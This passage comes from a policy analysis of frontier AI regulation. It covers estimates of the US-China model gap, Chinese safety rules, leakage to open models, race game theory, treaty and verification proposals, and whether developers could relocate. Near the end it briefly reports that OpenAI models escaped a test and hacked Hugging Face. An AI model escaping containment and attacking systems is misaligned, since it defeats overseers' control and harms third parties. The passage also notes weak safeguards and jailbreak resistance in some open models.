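The example leaves out that the rivals depend on the leader. Chinese developers learn from published American research, and American companies accuse some of them of distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the rivals lost half a month for every month the Americans lost, the 10% slowdown would take 6.7 years to use up a four-month lead.

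The example also treats both sides' speed as fixed. Export controls could slow the rivals further, while AI systems that do AI research could make a short lead much more valuable. A rule might also prevent an accident that would have forced a longer stop. The example doesn't show how large a lead a country needs, which is the hardest part of the argument to settle.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

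In July 2026, the Axios article *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* claimed that a new model from Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead. The model had overtaken the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see, but broader measurements put Chinese developers several months behind.

Epoch AI uses an index of scores from many benchmarks to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical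 resamples of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap grew to six months.

The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The four-month figure is therefore at the low end of the estimates that the same data support.

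The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China, because American companies also release open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The distinction may have mattered little in the spring of 2026, when Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, but a single strong closed model from China could change that. The comparison also omits unreleased models. Leading American companies sometimes hold back their best ones, so the true gap could be larger.

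Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that they were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models the institute had tested in 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. The institute also tested the models on breaking into a simulated company network, a 32-step task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

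AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also can't show whether Chinese developers will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

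A few studies compare American and Chinese models directly. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, though its data include no models from 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing office, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

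Measuring the gap in percentages can give a very different impression. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. When the best models all score well, a few points can represent months of work. Tom's Hardware cites a different index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. It suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American developers improve their defences against distillation.

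Public benchmarks probably overstate the performance of open models as well. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers cannot train for. Overall, the evidence suggests a lead of roughly four to nine months. That lead would survive one or two substantial delays, but not a rule that stops development for several months every year.

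China's ability to close the gap depends more on chips than on the advantages people usually mention. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that electricity is of little use without enough advanced chips and memory. She also doubts that researchers are leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. These points make it unlikely that China would overtake the United States during a short slowdown. They give less reason to doubt that it could catch up, because a follower can copy what the leader has already shown to work.

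### What China requires of its own developers

China requires security assessments and registration for public AI services, although people who make the competitiveness argument often assume that the rival is unregulated. Its main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), makes providers responsible for what their models produce and for the legality of their training data. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

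A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set out how to test a model for the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. These requirements are more specific than anything in California's law, which lets each developer write its own safety plan.

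But the 31 risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The list is not aimed at the catastrophic risks that American frontier laws cover. The Interim Measures also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model and use it in-house without this approval.

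CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models used for comparison, though GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with exploits and offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards.

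Chinese rules weaken the claim that regulation burdens only American companies, because Chinese developers also spend time and money on approval. The other half of the competitiveness argument is that Chinese models are less safe against misuse, and Chinese rules do little to weaken that claim.

### Leakage to foreign models

Leakage occurs when a regulated activity shifts to developers or places that the rule does not cover. A hacker blocked by an American safeguard can download a Chinese model instead. So can a business that finds American models too expensive or too restricted. An American cloud company could rent out Chinese models if training its own became too difficult.

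Suppose a safeguard on American models stops 100 attacks, and 30 of the attackers then succeed with a Chinese model. Leakage is 30%, and the safeguard still prevents 70 attacks. For the most advanced attacks, leakage should be low at first, because no open model can carry them out, and then rise as open models improve. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. A rule for the leading models can therefore provide a few months of protection against each new danger, but not much more unless rivals adopt similar safeguards.

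Lawmakers cause some of the leakage by the way they define which models a rule covers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and about a tenth of California's. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. A European company that switches from GPT-5 to V4-Pro may therefore be switching to a model outside the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, although the European Commission can designate a smaller model individually. The White House's voluntary reviews similarly cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

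The number of customers who would switch because of regulation is harder to estimate, since Chinese models are already much cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's attack simulation cost about $85 a run with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Customers who pay for Opus despite the difference are unlikely to leave if compliance adds a few percent to its price. They are more likely to leave if a safeguard blocks useful work or they have to wait a long time for a launch.

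### Light rules and the use of a lead

Defenders of regulation often reply that light rules will barely slow the leading developers, who already do much of what such rules require, including testing their models and publishing safety plans. Stein-Perlman answers that such rules don't improve safety much either. He does credit them with some smaller benefits: they make less cautious developers take more care, stop the leaders from becoming much less safe, and may make later regulation more productive. The second benefit could be larger than he suggests, because a developer under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary precaution just when it is most needed. But the defenders' reply applies only to light rules, since rules strict enough to change what the leading developers do would cause some delay.

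Another reply is that a lead helps safety only if the leading country eventually uses the extra time on safety work. A country that is six months ahead can do three months of extra testing and still be in front.

The other side answers that the country should save its lead for later. A month of testing may be worth more when models are more dangerous and researchers know better what to test for, and any part of the lead used up now won't be available then. A lead may also make it easier for the leading developers to coordinate. And if a rule made the country lose its lead, the government might repeal the rule, leaving the country with neither.

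This answer works only if governments eventually stop saving the lead and use some of it. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She suspects that fear of China would make any lead seem too small. If she is right, saving the lead would become a permanent reason not to regulate. Governments could avoid this by saying in advance which capabilities would justify a delay and how much of the lead they would use.

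A government that fears losing its lead can also protect it by admitting more foreign researchers, catching more chip smugglers or approving power lines faster. These measures would not make a badly designed safety rule harmless. But if a government neglects them and objects only to safety rules, it is reasonable to doubt that keeping its lead is its main concern.

### How to tell whether a rule cost a country its lead

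The first requirement is to compare the gap before and after the rule using the same method. A small effect would take time to appear. Epoch AI's two ways of testing the same models give answers two months apart. A 10% slowdown amounts to 1.2 months of lost progress a year, so it would have to last more than a year and a half to change the gap by that much.

Anyone making this case would also have to show that the rule caused the change. The developers' internal schedules could show whether staff were waiting for an approval or for more chips. If the rule was responsible, domestic developers below its threshold should have slowed less than those above it. Foreign developers' progress matters too, because a rival that speeds up can close the gap even if the rule has delayed nobody.

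California's law came into force in January 2026, and AISI's measurements show a smaller gap in hacking ability that summer than in 2025. This is weak evidence against the law, because the law doesn't make developers wait before training or releasing a model. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, which used a different test, doesn't show that the gap kept shrinking. Access to chips and defences against distillation also changed during 2026, so even a clear trend in the gap would be hard to attribute to a safety rule.

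## The case for international agreement

A government worries less that limiting its own developers will help a rival if the rival accepts the same limit at the same time. Supporters of international agreement therefore consider a joint commitment the only dependable basis for rules that substantially slow developers down.

### Why two countries might race when neither wants to

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to hold their AI developers back or let them race. Three quantities matter:

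- g, what a country gains by racing while the other holds back
- l, what a country loses by holding back while the other races
- c, the cost to each country of the extra danger that every racing country creates

As an invented example, suppose g and l are 3, c is 2, and both countries score 0 if both hold back. If A races alone, it scores 3 − 2 = 1 and B scores −3 − 2 = −5. If both race, neither gains ground on the other and each bears the danger twice, so each scores −2 − 2 = −4. The table gives A's score first.

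| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A scores 1 by racing instead of 0, and if B races, A scores −4 instead of −5. The same goes for B, so both race and score −4, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A holds back alone, its score drops from −4 to −5. If both promise restraint and keep the promise, each scores 0.

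Acting alone becomes rational when c is larger than both g and l. With c at 4, for example, A should hold back even if B races, because it then scores −7 instead of −8. When a rule hardly slows anyone, as with required incident reports, g and l are small and a country can adopt it without waiting for a treaty. A comfortable lead also reduces l for a while. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. But Gan also finds that some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk while raising the world's, because the follower catches up just when the models are most dangerous.

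The game changes if g is smaller than c but l is still larger than c. With g at 1, A scores −1 by racing alone, so it prefers to hold back if B does and to race if B races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is dangerous enough to have this form, which it calls a trust dilemma. An agreement then only has to give each government good evidence that the other is holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to penalize cheating.

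Neither kind of agreement will attract governments that think racing is good for everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development earns more points than safe development in every round, even when both players choose it. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, compared with 68 each for two who never did, provided they avoided a disaster in which they would lose everything. Safety was therefore the better joint choice only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 13%. Leaders who think the danger is small will see no reason to negotiate, even if they trust each other.

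### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agreement that gives every government a commercial reason to join. A new International AI Organization would work out minimum standards with national regulators. It would certify governments, not companies, after checking that a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

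In one version, a government has to license three things before it gets its certificate:

- the development and release of models above a training threshold, for instance 10^24 operations
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which may not serve unlicensed developers

National officials would inspect developers, so an American laboratory would open its records only to American officials. Governments care about this because some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to inspect developers for it.

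Aviation already works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments meet them. If one does not, the agency can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would let countries such as France press the American government to regulate its developers by denying those developers access to their markets.

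Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually hurts the government that does it, so each government hopes that another will act. Under this condition, members would punish violators by default, and a member would need to make a political effort to avoid doing so. There is some evidence that trade restrictions help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study, led by Steven Hoffman, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with a trade component were much more likely to succeed.

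The threat would work much better against a small country than against the United States. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up most of the best models. Few would, and the organisation would probably find a reason to certify the country anyway. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a few large markets left, others could follow one after another.

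The great powers would also have to agree on who runs the organisation. They share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they are rivals in AI. One option is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give other countries less say. The proposal also leaves out military AI, where the rivalry is strongest.

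### A treaty that limits training

A stricter agreement would stop the race instead of regulating it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group whose founder argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

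The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, used 38 times the upper limit.

To enforce this, the coalition would first locate existing AI chips, then track new ones as they leave the factory. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At the working speed assumed earlier for Huawei's Horinger site, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Training outside the monitored facilities would therefore be very slow.

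The draft also bans research that would make models more capable. Scher and colleagues consider this unfortunate but necessary, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After three years, a legal training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

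An executive council would make the main decisions by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto the recommendations of the treaty's technical body. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would get no AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

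Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. Someone who puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to accept them, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later.

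Governments would also want to know how an agreement could end and how they could leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The shortest time taken to build a frontier data centre so far is around four months, so a member that saw a non-member start building one could still leave in time to stay ahead.

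### Catching a cheat in time

People often object that nobody could verify such a treaty. The payoff table gives a partial answer. Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back, and A secretly races. If B does not notice, A scores 1 instead of 0. If B notices in time and races too, both score −4. When p is the chance that B notices in time, A can expect

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p

This is negative once p is above 20%, so inspectors could miss most violations and a cheater would still expect to lose by cheating. But inspectors have to find a violation while B still has time to respond, and B has to be willing to do so.

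Gan's model shows how that time could run out. Countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. With less warning, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it keeps the agreement from ever working. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the dates mean little, but any treaty that lets chips accumulate would face the same problem.

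Researchers have so far demonstrated only parts of what inspectors would have to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate AI computers, confirm that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that test results are genuine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a single analysis for the claim that governments could detect a hidden site with 10,000 H100 equivalents, and notes that attempts at concealment need more study. A site of that size could exceed the draft treaty's upper limit in about three days. A site a tenth as large could exceed it in a month, and nobody has established whether governments could find a site that small. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on tracking every chip from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other and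 how they would respond to a violation.

Research is even harder to inspect than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that few people can currently advance the frontier and that they need computing power to test their ideas. It also says that AI systems will probably automate this research. Inspectors would then have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

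### Relying on each other's regulators

Countries can also cooperate without a new organisation or a treaty. Experts who met at Oxford to discuss a planned British law wanted Parliament to write it with its effects abroad in mind, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024).

The law would cover any company, British or foreign, whose systems could cause "substantial and foreseeable" harm in the United Kingdom. British officials would rely on a foreign regulator's assurance about a model wherever that assurance was credible, but would keep the power to step in during an emergency. If other countries adopted the same approach, a developer could go through one thorough evaluation instead of half a dozen, and a small country could benefit from tests it could not afford to run. The experts also hoped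 for a "London Effect", a British counterpart of the Brussels Effect.

The scheme requires a foreign regulator worth relying on. British and American government testers have already assessed Kimi K3 together, so the two countries can cooperate on technical work. But Britain would be relying on an American office that developers can refuse to deal with. Britain's own rules are also incomplete, and the government's list of AI measures in September 2026 included no frontier AI bill.

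Mutual recognition also does nothing about the race, because it does not commit any country to holding back. It does make regulation cheaper by saving developers duplicated work.

### National and multilateral action compared

| | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for an emergency order, often years for a statute | Usually years, though a small group can move faster |
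| Coverage | Developers based in the country or selling there | Developers in all member countries, and outsiders through trade limits |
| Enforcement | Inspections, fines and courts | Members' own authorities, backed by trade limits or the threat that others will stop complying |
| Ease of revision | One legislature or agency can change the rule | Members must consent, unless they have given a vote or a technical body the power to change it |
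| Legitimacy for countries without developers | They have no vote | They can have a seat, but voting rules may give them little influence |

National regulation and international agreement overlap more than the table suggests, because an agreement needs national laws to carry it out. An agreement also doesn't guarantee everyone a fair say. Under the draft treaty, Indonesia or Nigeria would have to accept limits set by the United States and China. They would still have more say than if the leading companies coordinated among themselves. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to such coordination in September 2026 because a few Silicon Valley companies would be "setting the bar", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

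### What exists in December 2026

No international agreement yet limits the training of frontier models or lets one country inspect another's data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It requires them to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

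In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can give orders to developers. A network of government AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, develops shared testing methods. The United States and Britain belong to the network, but China was not a founding member. The network's members have no duty to act on test results.

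In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American text uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

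The warning channel could be useful fairly soon, but it also needs domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments must first make their major companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. In the United States, only state law requires such reports so far. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The AI arrangement was part of an eight-point consensus that included a tariff deal, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so a new trade dispute could easily interrupt it.

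On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, proposed exploring an international institution that could set AI standards, help with verification and call states together when models cross a capability threshold. On the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN and hopes the election will make a pact more likely. The new Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but the president still negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve them only by a two-thirds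 vote.

Canada has the most specific proposal, a Technology Stability Board. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate AI models before release. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations that its members are not legally obliged to follow. Such a board could be set up without a treaty, but it would then depend on developers' cooperation or national law for access to unreleased models. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the need for the board urgent but would not say whether it was definitely going ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

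### The ozone precedent

People who want countries to act first and negotiate later can point to the ozone layer. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would damage the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before any international limit.

The ban showed that companies could replace CFCs in sprays at little cost, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. From 1990, members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, so a producer that stayed out lost customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, later, money to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually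 joined. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to take part and comply.

So national law did come first, but circumstances made it an easy choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country followed, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the payoff table's terms, c was far larger than g and l. The CFC case gives little support for one country halting its AI developers on its own, because a country that kept making CFCs gained some sales but no military advantage.

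CFCs were also easier to police. Scientists can measure them in the air, and they traced much of the rise in one banned CFC's emissions after 2012 to eastern China. A secret training run leaves nothing comparable to measure. Customs officers can also check a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell from inspecting a car which AI model helped design it. The protocol's members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. The import rule that Trager and colleagues propose would face the same difficulty.

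Finally, the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol. At present it is the main opponent of a comparable agreement on AI.

### Slow negotiations and weak terms

International agreements have a reputation for being slow, and AI changes quickly. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample, since formal negotiations took only nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987. Trager and colleagues think countries could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, starting with a small group if necessary. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a training limit immediately for 30 days when waiting would be dangerous. But these arrangements save time only once the important governments want an agreement. Until then, the only binding limits on frontier developers come from national law.

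Another objection is that countries will agree only on what the most reluctant of them accepts. For many measures this does limited harm, because a minimum standard need not stop a member from going further. Members can also strengthen weak terms later. The Montreal Protocol first called for halving CFC use, but in 1990 its members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The protocol made this easier by allowing a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, even for members that voted against the change.

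That reply works for AI rules that place little burden on developers, such as incident reporting. It is weaker for rules that slow development, because a country that goes much further than the agreement requires is again holding back alone, which scores −5 in the table. The agreement itself therefore has to set strict enough limits on development, and the United States and China both have to accept them.

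## Whether developers would move or withhold their models

No treaty yet limits frontier developers, so governments have to rely on national laws, which developers may try to escape. If a developer can easily move abroad, its home government loses the power to inspect it and give it orders. A foreign market's rules also lose most of their force if the developer can easily do without that market. People who prioritize competitiveness warn of both outcomes.

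Moving headquarters takes a company's directors, records and bank accounts out of the old home government's reach, but the company must still follow the rules wherever it sells. A developer could instead keep its headquarters and train its models abroad. That helps it avoid only laws that depend on where the training happens, as copyright law often does. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had broken British copyright law by training an image generator on Getty's pictures, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. SB 53 and the AI Act apply wherever the training takes place, so training abroad does little to avoid them.

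A developer can also stay where it is and withhold a product from a market with strict rules, but it then loses all the revenue the product would have earned there. Delaying the product costs less and gives the developer time to comply or to bargain with the regulator.

### Regulate, evade, extend

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest between governments and AI companies as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply with the rule or evade it. The government then either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that still finds compliance too expensive can leave the market.

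Within one country, the game can therefore end in no regulation, compliance, withdrawal, or partial evasion, in which some companies comply while others keep selling products that break the rule. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion is expensive or if they fear the government will respond to it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that fear. Suppose complying costs a developer k = €60 million and evading costs e = €20 million, for lawyers and a new office in another country. If the government extends its law, the developer has to comply after all and has wasted the €20 million. With q as the chance that this happens, evasion is cheaper on average if

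e + q × k < k, or q < 1 − e ÷ k

The developer in the example will evade the rule if it thinks the chance is below 67%. Its revenue doesn't appear in the formula, because it keeps its customers whether it complies or evades. Revenue matters only when it is deciding whether to leave the market, and leaving makes sense when complying costs more than the market is worth.

Other countries can change the result by offering the developer incentives to move. Lancieri and colleagues stress that governments compete for AI companies and investment. If another country paid €15 million of the developer's moving costs, e would fall to €5 million, and evasion would be worthwhile unless the chance of a response exceeded 92%. Small countries have the most to gain from such offers, because they get the jobs and tax revenue while most of the people lax rules might harm live elsewhere. Ireland, for example,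 has about 1% of the EU's population and hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies.

In June 2024 Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies captured this regulator and so prevented enforcement of the GDPR, but Meta's postponement suggests that their claim is too sweeping for AI.

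*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri and colleagues, describes four possible results when many countries regulate AI at once. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, agree on common rules, follow the standard of one powerful jurisdiction, or insist on their own rules until companies have to build separate products. If governments tolerate gaps between their laws, companies can choose lenient ones, but if each government closes the gaps on its own terms, the market splits up. The article suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs with shared rules.

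Lancieri and colleagues considered worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels Effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They also thought President Trump's repeal of earlier AI safety measures in January 2025 might encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. Most frontier developers outside China were already there, so this incentive made little difference to them, and it matters more whether they could leave the United States.

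### Leaving the United States

Frontier AI developers probably could not move out of the US, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems. To escape the US government completely, a developer would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it. The essay argues that the president could stop most of this without asking Congress.

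The first legal power is export control. Taking advanced chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company isn't selling them, so a developer would need permission to take its own. It couldn't move them secretly either, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions.

The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve foreign landlords, banks or suppliers, so the government could freeze the company's funds and perhaps forbid the transfer of its model parameters. Managers who went ahead could face prison.

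A desperate company might abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its place at the frontier unless it were already very far ahead. Chip makers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Any international bank that does business in the United States would also have to refuse to serve it.

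The essay also argues that the government would want to use these powers. Both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and a developer's departure would be front-page news that no president could easily ignore. If so, developers can't credibly threaten to leave the country when Congress considers a law they dislike.

Critics point out that the same government has approved chip sales to China and let American companies build data centres in the Gulf. Redwood Research replies that those exports earn money for American companies and that Washington can stop them later, whereas it could hardly force a company that had moved abroad to come back. The distinction is fair, but it matters only if the president accepts it.

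A developer that moved its headquarters to Europe but kept renting data centres in Texas or Ohio would only partly escape American control. It would have few chips to export if, like OpenAI and Anthropic, it owned very little of the hardware it runs on, and American officials could no longer question its directors at home. But they could still order its cloud provider to cut it off, and the developer could lose the licence exemption that the November 2026 chip rule gives American buyers.

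Critics also doubt that existing export rules cover a model's parameters. The emergency act exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that parameters qualify. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. But a legally doubtful power can still work for long enough to serve its purpose, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

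The argument is weakest if a developer leaves gradually. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer could move by installing each new generation abroad, without shipping old ones. Staff can leave too. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and the US government did not try to stop them. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to provoke the government, but the warning signs would be less obvious and an order to stop it would be harder to justify. Lack of money may be the bigger obstacle, because few places outside the United States and China could finance a frontier developer.

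### Leaving California

A developer could move from San Francisco to Austin without an export licence. The Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state* (2026) reports that 533 more companies left California than moved in during 2023. Chevron moved its headquarters to Houston, and Tesla, Oracle and Public Storage also moved theirs to Texas or elsewhere. Businesses complain about taxes, housing and energy prices, and regulation in general.

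There is no public record of a frontier developer leaving because of SB 53 or any other AI law. The closest case is SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, but Elon Musk announced its move to Texas in July 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53, and blamed a state law on how schools handle pupils' gender identity. Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026).

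OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

This doesn't show that developers would accept every rule. SB 53 costs a large developer very little, and a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply while it sold to Californians. A cap on training would be much more expensive to obey, and no American state has tried one.

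### Threats and what followed

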